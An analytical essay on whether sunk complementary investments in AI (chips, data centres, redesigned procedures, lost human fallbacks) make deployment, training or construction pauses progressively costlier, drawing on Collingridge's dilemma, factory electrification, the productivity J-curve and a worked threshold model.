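# Do sunk complementary investments make it progressively harder to pause AI deployment?

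## What is the claim, and what would a pause stop?

Companies and governments are spending heavily on data centres, the power plants that feed them, redesigned office procedures and retrained staff. These investments pay off mainly while artificial intelligence (AI) stays in use. If nobody can recover the spending, deciding to pause AI may be harder in five years than it is today. Whether it will be, and in what sense, depends partly on the economics of investment and partly on politics and law.

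A hypothetical insurer shows how the difficulty could arise. It employs 600 people in a call centre at a cost of $30 million a year. It then spends $25 million connecting an AI supplier's model to its claims database and rewriting its procedures, and moves its customer calls to the new system, which costs $10 million a year to run. The agents leave and the lease on the call centre lapses. Some time later, a regulator orders companies to stop using such AI systems for twelve months, and the insurer has no call-centre staff to take over from the AI.

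Real companies have moved in this direction, though not as far. *Humans actually prefer talking to an AI than a support person* (Mangalam, 2026) reported that British Gas was cutting 1,300 customer service roles as its chief executive argued that people were moving to digital channels and AI tools. In the same month, Uber laid off 10 percent of its customer service team in favour of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). Wholesale replacement still looks rare. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the consultancy Gartner, in which 21% had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. That is roughly 3.5% across all the organisations surveyed. Another 7% of the leaders had already rehired people after earlier cuts, so a company can get its old capacity back, but it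 has to recruit and train new staff and recover knowledge that left with the old ones. Hiring freezes, which 45% of the leaders reported, also reduce that capacity, but less visibly.

The claim is that building makes stopping harder. AI attracts complementary investment, which is spending on assets or skills that are worth more when AI is in use. Much of this investment is a sunk cost, meaning the money cannot be recovered, so the owners and users of the assets lose if AI stops. Each year of building adds more of these assets, which increases the losses from stopping.

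Any step in this argument can fail. A power station built for a data centre can sell its electricity to a town instead, so only part of its cost is sunk. Computer chips become obsolete within years, and if companies scrap them faster than they buy new ones, the stock at risk will shrink.

### Why money already spent can still matter

A rational decision-maker ignores sunk costs. The insurer's $25 million cannot be recovered whether or not the regulator acts, so it should not affect the decision. Keeping the system running because it was expensive would be the sunk cost fallacy. If the claim were only that people hate to write off past spending, it would describe an error that a well-advised regulator could avoid.

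But the spending also changed what the insurer owns, and so what it could lose from now on. Suppose the new system will be obsolete after five years whether or not anyone uses it. Before the insurer builds it, a year of AI support would cost $15 million, made up of $10 million to run the system and $5 million for that year's share of the $25 million outlay. A year of the call centre costs $30 million, so forbidding AI for that year would cost the insurer $15 million in lost savings.

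Once the system exists, the insurer can no longer avoid the $5 million share, and a year's halt costs it the full $20 million difference between the call centre and the system's running costs. Economists call this $20 million a quasi-rent, meaning what an asset already built earns above its running costs and above what it would earn in its next best use. (Here the next best use is worth nothing, because the software fits only this insurer.)

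The remaining loss depends on the fallback, meaning the people, skills and systems that could do the work if AI were switched off. With the call centre gone, the insurer might have to spend another $15 million finding and training agents, which would bring the cost of the halt to $35 million. In this example, the missing fallback adds three times as much to the cost of stopping as the sunk investment does. The ratio depends on the figures chosen, but the two effects are separate, because a company can invest heavily in AI and keep its fallback, or invest very little and lose it.

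The insurer's conversion raises the amount of harm a halt must prevent to be worth ordering. A year's halt that prevents $50 million of harm is worth ordering before the conversion and still worth ordering after it. A halt that prevents $25 million of harm is worth ordering before the conversion but not after, although the danger is the same and nobody has reasoned badly.

Irreversibility is a stronger condition than a high cost of return. It means that going back to the old technology is impossible, or may be impossible, once the new one is in use. The insurer can go back, but slowly and at some expense. It could not if, for example, only the departed agents understood the terms of policies sold decades ago and they had left no record of them.

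### Three kinds of pause

How much an interruption would cost depends on what it interrupts, and people use the word "pause" for at least three different measures.

A deployment pause temporarily stops either all use of AI systems or their introduction into new uses. A halt to all use would idle nearly everything in the chain, including the insurer's software and procedures, its employees' skill in working with the system, the chips that process customers' requests and the buildings that house them. A halt to new uses would leave all of that running and interrupt only projects that companies had started but not completed, such as a competitor's half-finished conversion.

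The US government has tried something close to a halt in use, but only against a single supplier. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models of the AI company Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted military use of them. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that most agencies had to stop immediately, while the Pentagon got six months to phase out technology already embedded in military platforms. That difference fits the claim, since the Pentagon got longer to stop because the technology was more deeply embedded there. The order was still much milder than a general deployment pause, because agencies could switch to Anthropic's competitors, whereas a general pause would leave them with whatever fallback they had kept.

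A training pause temporarily halts the development of more capable models but leaves existing ones in use. The insurer would hardly notice one at first. The pause would idle research teams and some of the computing clusters that companies use for training, though the companies could use many of the same chips to serve customers. The larger loss might fall on investors who had paid for data centres because they expected better models to run in them.

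A construction moratorium is a temporary ban on building new data centres. It idles land, designs, equipment on order and places in the queue for a grid connection. The insurer and the data centre that serves it can keep operating, and existing data centres may become more valuable because the ban keeps out new competitors.

New York's pause, the first statewide one in the United States, is narrower than the word "moratorium" suggests. Under a July 2026 order, the state's environmental department withholds discretionary permits for building or expanding data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). Projects that need only local permission may go ahead, and the order exempts facilities that mainly serve research, education, manufacturing or medical care.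 Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gave the pause's length as "up to one year", but Davis Wright Tremaine found that it lasts until the state completes an environmental review for which the order sets no deadline. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the value of the halted development at $10 billion.

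Davis Wright Tremaine's list of unsettled legal questions includes whether developers who have already spent substantial sums hold "vested rights", which a later change in the rules cannot simply take away. If New York's courts decide that they do, past spending will legally protect a project even where that spending is economically irrelevant.

Demands to restrict data centre construction have so far grown even as building has continued, which is evidence against a simple version of the claim. By July 2026, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, although most of the restrictions in force were municipal (Data Center Watch 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). In December, a stricter New York law was on its way to the governor (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far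 Enough*). These demands are weak evidence about other kinds of pause, because a construction moratorium mostly affects people who have not built yet and takes nothing away from anyone who already relies on AI.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that technologies are easy to control early and hard to control late predates the current AI industry. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave it its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harms to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

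Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, change had become difficult. Collingridge attributed this to entrenchment, in which people adapt other technologies to the new one until changing it means changing them as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, puts more weight on the groups that gather around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. Complementary investment contributes to both processes, since it ties other assets to AI and gives their owners a reason to defend it.

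Writers on AI policy now cite the dilemma routinely. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, do so while noting that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Fewer mention that Collingridge thought there was a way out, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*

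Collingridge had no faith in better forecasting. He advised accepting ignorance and making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little expense. According to Genus and Stirling, that means keeping several technical options alive, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown, so that a mistake sinks less money. Collingridge also listed the marks of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A very large data centre has most of these, while the insurer's chatbot has almost none and becomes hard to reverse only when the call centre closes.

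Collingridge also warned of a "hedging circle", using energy supply as the example. To be safe, planners forecast generous growth in demand and build enough to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth appears to confirm the forecast. If AI computing follows the same pattern, heavy use of a new data centre will be poor evidence that society needed it.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and a buyer has to decide how much of it to buy. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be pollution to monitor. If early ignorance is as deep as Collingridge held, a buyer who is advised to pay for flexibility cannot tell how much is enough. Croy answers that ignorance is rarely complete, and that developers should keep at least some easily corrected options among those they pursue. The objection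 is somewhat weaker for AI, because a company can estimate what it would cost to keep part of its call centre open, even if it cannot say how likely it is to need that part.

The *UCLA Law Review* article argues that experience refutes the extreme form of the dilemma, in which control always comes too late. Rich democracies put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. They have also run nuclear power and civil aviation with layers of built-in precaution, and in the 1970s scientists accepted a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments while experts assessed the risks. The article is less encouraging about artificial intelligence, which it groups with technologies so diffuse and loosely defined that rules tend to miss their target. Cars are also an imperfect precedent for a deployment pause, which would be more disruptive. Cleaner engines left the cars, the roads and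 the suburbs in use, so most of the complementary investment kept its value.

### What "harder" means

A pause can become harder in three ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Pausing can become costlier to society as a whole. This is the cost in the insurer's arithmetic once we add up everyone's losses and subtract everyone's gains. The gains have to be subtracted because an order that moves customers from one AI supplier to another may badly hurt the first supplier's shareholders while society as a whole loses little.

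A pause can also meet opposition from stronger interests as the industry grows richer and more people's jobs and savings depend on it. People oppose a pause because of what they would lose themselves, even if others would gain what they lose, so they can block one that would do society little overall harm. Opposition can also fail to form when the losses are large but spread across people who never organise.

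A pause can also become unenforceable in practice, when a government can announce it but cannot make it happen. The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic is a small example. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) described some military users complying slowly and others preparing to return to Anthropic's platform because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said that IT staff hated the order because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". That complaint is about a complementary investment in skills. Waiting was reasonable, as a federal judge struck down the blacklisting in August (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), although an appeals court upheld it in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

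The same investment can push these in opposite directions. Putting more of the world's AI computing into a few enormous data centres gives their owners a lot to lose from a pause and the means to resist one, but it also leaves inspectors with fewer buildings to visit.

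## Why does AI need so much investment around it?

The insurer had to spend $25 million on software links and new procedures before its AI system could take calls. Economists have studied similar spending around steam power, electricity and computing, which they call general purpose technologies. Such technologies are used across many sectors, keep improving, and prompt further innovation in those sectors.

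Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, count chatbots, predictive algorithms and software agents among these technologies. They quote the 1995 definition by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg: "pervasiveness, inherent potential for technical improvements, and 'innovational complementarities'". The last phrase means that a better core technology makes innovation more profitable in the sectors that use it, and that innovation there makes it more profitable to improve the core technology.

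Suppose rewriting an insurer's claims procedures costs $8 million and saves $200,000 for every percentage point of claims that an AI model can settle without help. If the best model settles 30% of claims, the savings would be $6 million, so the insurer leaves its procedures alone. A model that settles 60% would save $12 million, so the insurer rewrites them. Once fifty such insurers have rewritten their procedures, raising the share of claims settled from 60% to 70% is worth another $2 million to each, or $100 million in total, and the model's developer can charge for part of that. If no insurer had rewritten its procedures, the same improvement would have earned the developer nothing from insurers.

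Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought such a loop would tend to run too slowly if left alone, because developers and users each pay for their own innovations but collect only part of the benefit. Halting one side of the loop weakens the other but doesn't stop it. Under a training pause, the best model stays at 60%, and insurers for which the rewriting is already profitable can continue it. Some may even speed up, since no better model will arrive during the pause to make their work obsolete. Complementary investment can therefore keep growing throughout a training pause, so a deployment pause may cost more at the end of the training pause than at the start.

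A halt to new uses fixes the number of insurers that can benefit from a better model, which lowers the developer's return on making one. How much this slows development depends on how long developers expect the halt to last, because they may keep training models for customers they hope to win afterwards.

### How electricity changed the factory

The loop can take decades, and economists' usual example is the electrification of American factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, which generates electric current, to explain why rapid innovation in computing had raised measured productivity so little.

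Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes what factory owners had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

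Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but early adopters mostly just put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. During the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1% of total costs.

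The larger gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Removing the belts also made room overhead for travelling cranes and skylights. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

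Even so, unit drive became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Output per hour worked in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Devine attributes part of this acceleration to unit drive.

David, quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, blamed the delay on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Devine likewise found that few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their product lines. Cheap power had to become widely available too. Factories' own generators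 supplied 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 power companies supplied 57%.

Sunk investment in steam thus delayed the switch to electricity for a generation. Once owners had rebuilt their factories for electricity, that investment would have made it harder to switch back. A mill that had only replaced its engine with a motor could have reversed the change, because the shafts and belts were still there. A factory designed for unit drive might have had a roof too light to carry shafting, a floor plan that no shaft could serve, and machines without pulleys. Devine documents the lighter buildings and redesigned machines but no return to steam, so the cost of going back is an inference. If it is right, that cost rose slowly while owners were installing motors and much faster when they rebuilt around them, so the share of factories with a motor would have been a poor measure of how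 hard electricity was to give up.

### The productivity J-curve

Much of what companies spend to make use of computers or AI goes into redesigned processes, well-kept data and trained staff. These are intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form. Accountants record a new factory building as an asset, but they treat most of the money and staff time that go into these as ordinary running costs.

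*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how redesigning business processes distorts measured total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital cannot explain. While employees are redesigning a process, they produce less of what the company sells, and the statistics do not count the new process as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the new process raises sales, but the statistics do not count it as an input, so measured productivity climbs above its true level, roughly forming a J over time.

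For a single type of equipment or software, the correction to annual growth is:

true growth − measured growth = (m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Here m is the total value created per dollar of measured investment, including unrecorded value, and s is measured investment as a share of the economy's output. With several types of investment, the total correction is the sum of the corrections for each type.

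If the insurer's accountants record $5 million of its $25 million as an investment in software and the rest as running costs, m is 5. Suppose that every company resembles the insurer, that recorded spending on AI software equals 1% of output, and that this spending grows by 30% a year while the stock of such software grows by 10%. The correction is 4 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.008, so official figures understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. Some years later, recorded spending on AI software equals 2% of output but grows by only 2% a year, while the stock grows by 8%. The correction is now 4 × 0.02 × (−0.06), or −0.0048, so official figures overstate productivity growth by about half a percentage point. When spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though the hidden assets have not shrunk.

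To estimate m, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared companies' stock market values with the assets on their books. Each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. They had no comparable company data for computers, so they assumed a ratio of 10, guided by a 2002 study that found about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital. The 2002 estimate had a standard error of about $4, so anything from $4 to $20 is plausible.

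With a ratio of 10, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculated that hidden investment around software had put true productivity 18.2% above the official level by the start of 2017. For computer hardware, the gap was 4.4%. The combined adjustment was about 22% in their working paper but 15.9% in the journal article (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021).

These figures depend heavily on the assumed ratio. If it were 4 instead of 10, each year's correction would be a third as large. The method also assumes investors price companies correctly. A high share price may reflect market power or excessive optimism as well as intangible assets, so applying the method during an AI boom could overstate intangible capital.

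The J-curve also doesn't explain why productivity growth has been so weak. Growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson's (2022) lecture slides on the same work. The 2018 paper put the American slowdown at 1.23 percentage points a year before correcting for hidden investment and 1.68 points after. The correction made the estimated slowdown larger because hidden investment had been large before 2004 too.

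The hidden assets matter more for a pause than the errors in the statistics do, because a government that counted only servers and purchased software would underestimate what a pause would leave idle. The J-curve also suggests that the loss depends on timing. Early on, companies have paid for reorganisation but gained little from it, so a pause would reduce current output only slightly, although their owners might never recover the money. A pause of the same length after the gains have arrived would reduce output much more.

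### What companies using AI have spent and gained

There still seems to be no reliable figure for how much intangible investment accompanies each dollar spent on AI. The 2018 working paper comes closest, but it calculates the ratio needed to explain the slowdown in American economic growth instead of measuring the actual ratio. Companies were then investing $26 to $39 billion a year in AI. Unrecorded intangible investment could account for the whole slowdown only if companies had put in another $2.70 to $4.10 for every dollar recorded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thought this "not implausible" for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when AI spending was much smaller.

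The evidence is better on how far companies have got in adopting AI. In late April 2026, 19.8% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), who cite this figure in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, wanted to distinguish such use from building AI into a company's operations. They took the passages about AI from the annual reports that 510 large listed companies filed between 2016 and 2025, and had a language model score each company from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI embedded across the business).

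In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used AI in production and expected a financial result from it. The combined share was 5% in 2022. Two-thirds of these high scorers were technology companies. Among insurers, 61% were at the pilot stage, 9% used AI in production and none had embedded it deeply, so the hypothetical insurer is well ahead of real ones. The scores could partly reflect how keen companies are to talk to investors about AI, but average scores by industry correlated strongly with the Census survey (0.76) and with 2025 data on business spending on AI products (0.87).

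Yu and colleagues then compared each company's profit margin with its own margin in other years, allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Outside the technology sector, margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when companies were piloting AI than when they did not use it, and 12.6 points higher when they had embedded it deeply. In the technology sector, margins showed no clear dip at the pilot stage and were about 5 points higher when AI was deeply integrated.

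This looks like a J-curve, but the early dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues also allowed for trends within each sector. The later gain remained, but only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached the highest score. Profitable companies may also find it easier to pay for AI, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the differences. Revenue per employee, their rough measure of productivity, was not significantly linked to adoption. They cite McElheran and colleagues (2025) for the idea that productivity falls before it rises, but in their own data they found this pattern only in profits.

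Capital spending as a share of revenue was also mostly unrelated to how far a company had adopted AI. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because most companies rent AI from cloud providers or pay a developer for each use, so they don't need to build their own data centres. The large increase in spending came from fewer than six technology companies. For 2026, Amazon projected capital spending of about $200 billion, Google $175 to $185 billion and Meta $115 to $135 billion.

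Adding the hidden spending implied by the 2018 calculation to these budgets would be a mistake. Even the lower ratio would imply more than $1.3 trillion a year of unrecorded investment on top of three companies' budgets, which is hard to believe when nearly four-fifths of the companies in the sample had not reached the production stage by 2025. Physical investment is ahead of the reorganisation meant to make it profitable. A handful of companies also own most of the new data centres, while the redesigned procedures belong to their many customers.

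### How much of this investment depends on AI?

If most companies rent their AI, they can cancel their subscriptions at little cost. But Yu and colleagues point out that the salaries of engineers and data scientists also appear in the accounts as running costs. A company cannot recover a year's salary that it paid someone to connect a model to its databases, even though its accounts show no asset to lose.

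How much a halt would put out of use depends on whether the work is specific to AI in general, to one supplier or to one model. The simple version of the insurer's arithmetic assumed that all $25 million of its work was useless without AI. A more realistic division might look like this:

| What the insurer paid for | Cost | What would put it out of use |
|---|---:|---|
| Instructions and tests tuned to one model | $2 million | The supplier withdraws that model |
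| Links to one supplier's software | $4 million | A regulator bars that supplier |
| Procedures in which AI handles whole calls | $10 million | A regulator halts all such systems |
| Cleaned-up claims records and simpler forms | $9 million | Neither a ban nor a halt |

Withdrawing the model leaves $2 million of work idle. Barring the supplier leaves $6 million idle, because the tuning can't be used either, and halting all such systems leaves $16 million idle. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Anthropic's models suggests that the supplier-specific part can be substantial even where competitors offer a substitute. Electrified factories had less of this problem because they could buy the type of current they needed from a power company or generate it themselves.

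The $9 million spent on records and forms can even make a pause cheaper, because human agents also work faster with clean records. Suppose this work would cut the cost of running the call centre from $30 million a year to $27 million. If the insurer still has a call centre, a year without AI would then cost it $17 million in lost savings instead of $20 million. Because a complementary investment can strengthen the fallback in this way, total spending "on AI" is a poor guide to how hard a pause would be unless we know what the money bought.

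Procedures built around AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, are the closest equivalent of a factory without shafts. Suppose one agent reads a claim, a second checks it against the policy, and a third approves the payment. The company may have no screens on which a person could do these jobs, no written instructions for them, and no manager who has supervised them. An assistant that drafts replies for an employee is more like the motor in the Taftville mill, because the company can switch it off and carry on more slowly, at least while the staff remember how to work without it.

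Most large companies still seem to be nearer the Taftville end. In 2025, 79% of the companies that Yu and colleagues studied had not got beyond a pilot, and 85% of the banks were at the pilot stage. This suggests that much of the AI-specific reorganisation has yet to happen. But the study's scores measure how important AI is to a company, not whether its staff could do without it, so even a company with the highest score might have kept a full human alternative.

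More capable AI could also need less investment around it. A system that can use the same screens, forms and written procedures as an employee needs few special connections, and a company that installs one may leave the human version of the process intact. AI that writes software can also make it cheaper to build links to a new supplier, which would make the company less dependent on the old one. Electric motors, by contrast, could not help redesign the factories that used them.

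It is less certain whether companies would keep the human version. Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push them to hand decisions to AI, because a process that could run at machine speed slows down when people must approve each step. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task, but an insurer whose rivals settle claims in minutes already faces a milder form of the same pressure.

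## When does capital already built raise the cost of a pause?

The insurer's arithmetic extends to a whole economy. The following model is only an illustration with invented numbers, so it can show which conditions matter but not how close any real country is to meeting them. If a government halts all use of AI for one year, society loses:

C(K) = b + (m − s) × K

K is the number of units of complementary capital in existence. After running costs, each unit earns m a year while AI is in use and s a year during a pause. For the insurer, s is well above zero for the cleaned-up claims records and zero for the procedures in which AI handles whole calls. The term b is the yearly benefit of AI that needs no complements, such as a chatbot explaining a letter from the tax office.

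What companies paid for the capital appears nowhere in the formula, just as the insurer's $25 million stopped counting once it was spent.

A pause is worth its cost if H, the harm it can be expected to avoid, is greater than C(K). Setting the two equal gives the amount of capital at which the pause stops being worthwhile:

K* = (H − b) / (m − s)

Suppose H is $100 billion, b is $20 billion, and a unit of capital earns $0.45 billion a year with AI and $0.20 billion without it. K* is 80 ÷ 0.25, or 320 units. Companies start with none of this capital and add 100 units a year, while the units they already have lose 25% of their earning power each year. They have the equivalent of 100 units after one year, 175 after two, 305 after five and 329 after six. The pause is therefore worth ordering at the end of year five but not year six.

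If capital instead loses 40% of its earning power each year, K levels off at 250, where the 100 new units only replace what the old ones lose. K never reaches 320, so the pause stays worthwhile however long companies keep building.

Both results change if the fallback decays. If the old staff leave and the old systems stop working, so that a unit of capital earns only $0.05 billion during a pause, the loss per unit rises from $0.25 billion to $0.40 billion and K* falls to 200. K passes this threshold in year three with 25% depreciation and in year four with 40%, so faster depreciation delays the crossing by only one year.

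The danger may also grow. If H rises by 5% a year, K* passes 400 in year four. With 25% depreciation, K can approach 400 but never exceed it, so K stays below K* from year four on.

| What changes | K* | K passes K* with 25% depreciation | K passes K* with 40% depreciation |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Nothing | 320 | Year 6 | Never |
| The fallback decays | 200 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| H grows 5% a year | Rises from 320 | Never | Never |
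| The fallback decays and H grows 5% a year | Rises from 200 | Year 4, but K* overtakes K again in year 12 | Never |
| Investment grows 10% a year | 320 | Year 4 | Year 6 |

In the fourth case, a pause costs more than the harm it would prevent between years four and eleven, but not before or after. A pause becomes worthwhile again after year eleven because the danger keeps growing when the capital stock has almost stopped growing.

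The last row matters because spending on AI has been growing. Short-lived capital keeps K down only while yearly investment stays roughly constant. Over a long enough period, K ends up above K* at any rate of depreciation if investment grows faster than the danger, and below K* if the danger grows faster.

H may also increase with K, since wider use of AI can expose more people to its failures. If each unit of capital adds $0.10 billion to the harm that a pause would avoid, the net loss per unit falls from $0.25 billion to $0.15 billion and the threshold rises to 533. If each unit adds more than $0.25 billion, building more capital makes a pause more worthwhile.

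This kind of lock-in also lasts only while companies keep investing. If they stopped after year six, K would fall from 329 to 247 within a year, and a pause would once again be worth ordering. A government that finds a deployment pause too expensive could therefore stop new investment first and wait for K to fall, provided the fallback doesn't decay in the meantime.

### How long do AI chips last?

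Chips strongly influence the real rate of depreciation. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection that about 60% of AI infrastructure spending over five years will go to computing hardware, 25% to power and cooling, and 15% to construction.

The dispute about how long chips last began over company accounts. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes how hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run the largest data centres, used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years and now use five or six. A longer assumed life lowers the yearly expense and raises reported profit. The investor Michael Burry estimated that the longer lives would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta extended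 most of its servers to five and a half. According to Hudson Labs, Amazon's change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year, and Meta's reduced its own by $2.92 billion.

Cooper is not persuaded that the longer lives are unreasonable. An accounting life is how long a company expects to use an asset, so companies with different replacement plans can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip.

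Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI chips remain useful for only one to three years. He relied partly on an unnamed Google architect, who thought that heat and electrical stress would destroy a heavily used chip within three years at most. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) presents fleet data that contradict this. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI computing.) Operators of one American research cluster replaced 0.36% of their A100 GPUs and 0.82% of their H100s a year, although these rates rest on only six replacements. Google and Microsoft retired older GPU models from their clouds after seven to nine years, for reasons other than chip failure. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs in France's Jean Zay supercomputer are busy 85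 to 94% of the time for five or six years, then are moved to lighter work.

Kshirsagar's better argument is that a chip can become uneconomical while it still works. A newer chip does more computing per watt, so a data centre with limited power may earn more by replacing the old one. In a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, he reported that in December 2025 an H100 (launched in 2022) rented for about $2.10 an hour and an A100 (launched in 2020) for $1.35. He thought these prices were barely above running costs. If he was right, the quasi-rent had almost disappeared, and owners would have lost very little by switching the chips off.

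Prices then rose, and by September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean reporter 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The two figures come from different price indexes, so the comparison is rough. Ornn, which sells such price data, reported in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% in March to 90% in September, while rents rose by 20%. Perhaps the best evidence is a contract, because a customer has committed money to it. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has signed one for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

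Second-hand prices look worse for chip owners. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reported that a used A100 sold for $1,900 in March 2026, down 84% from launch, and an older V100 for $60, down 99%. At a constant annual rate since launch, the A100 lost about 27% of its value a year and the V100 about 48%, close to the two rates in the model. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Gulf Times, 2026) reported that the chip designer Nvidia had proposed $500 billion of financing that relies on chip-backed loans, but some bankers and asset managers doubted that chips could serve as long-term collateral and wanted stronger guarantees.

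Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI chips have a working life of at least five or six years, but it comes from a period of shortage, when companies that could not get enough of the newest chips rented old ones instead. If supply catches up or demand weakens, older chips such as A100s could quickly become uneconomical.

National accountants use a rule of thumb that converts a software service life of three to five years into a depreciation rate of 33 to 55% a year, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). In the same proportion, chips would depreciate at about 28% a year if they lasted six years and 55% if they lasted three. At 55% and with constant investment, K would level off at 182 units, below even the threshold for an economy that has lost its fallback.

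### Why a short life is not the same as a cheap pause

Some of the disagreement about chip lifetimes has no bearing on a pause. Investment manager Chris Brightman argues that AI hardware becomes obsolete well before the end of its accounting life (Fortune, 2026). He calls hardware obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital together. Such a chip was a bad investment, but it can still earn more than its running costs, and its owner would lose that quasi-rent in a pause.

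*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes a chip's historical cost, which is what the company paid, from its value in use, which is what it will earn in the company's own business, and its exit value, which is what a buyer would pay today. The cost of a pause depends on value in use and on what the chip could earn elsewhere. Most buyers of used AI chips want them for AI, so a company that has to stop alone can sell its chips to another, but a general deployment pause removes those buyers too. Second-hand prices therefore overstate what the chips could earn elsewhere during a general pause.

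Even selling to a buyer outside AI would be difficult. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that operators rarely move installed server racks, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell the machines in the ordinary course of business. An operator that doesn't rent out a rack usually leaves it switched off, so s is probably close to zero for most AI chips.

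Short-lived assets also lose a larger share of their value in a pause. Ignoring interest, an asset whose earnings shrink by 25% a year makes 25% of its lifetime earnings in the first year, and one whose earnings shrink by 40% a year makes 40%. An optical fibre that will last another 25 years loses only about 4% of its remaining life in one idle year. In the model, K eventually levels off at 400 units with the slower rate, and a one-year pause costs the owners $100 billion, or 25% of what their capital would still have earned above its value without AI. With the faster rate, K levels off at 250 units and the pause costs them $62.5 billion, or 40%. Society as a whole loses less when capital is short-lived, but each owner has more reason to fight the pause.

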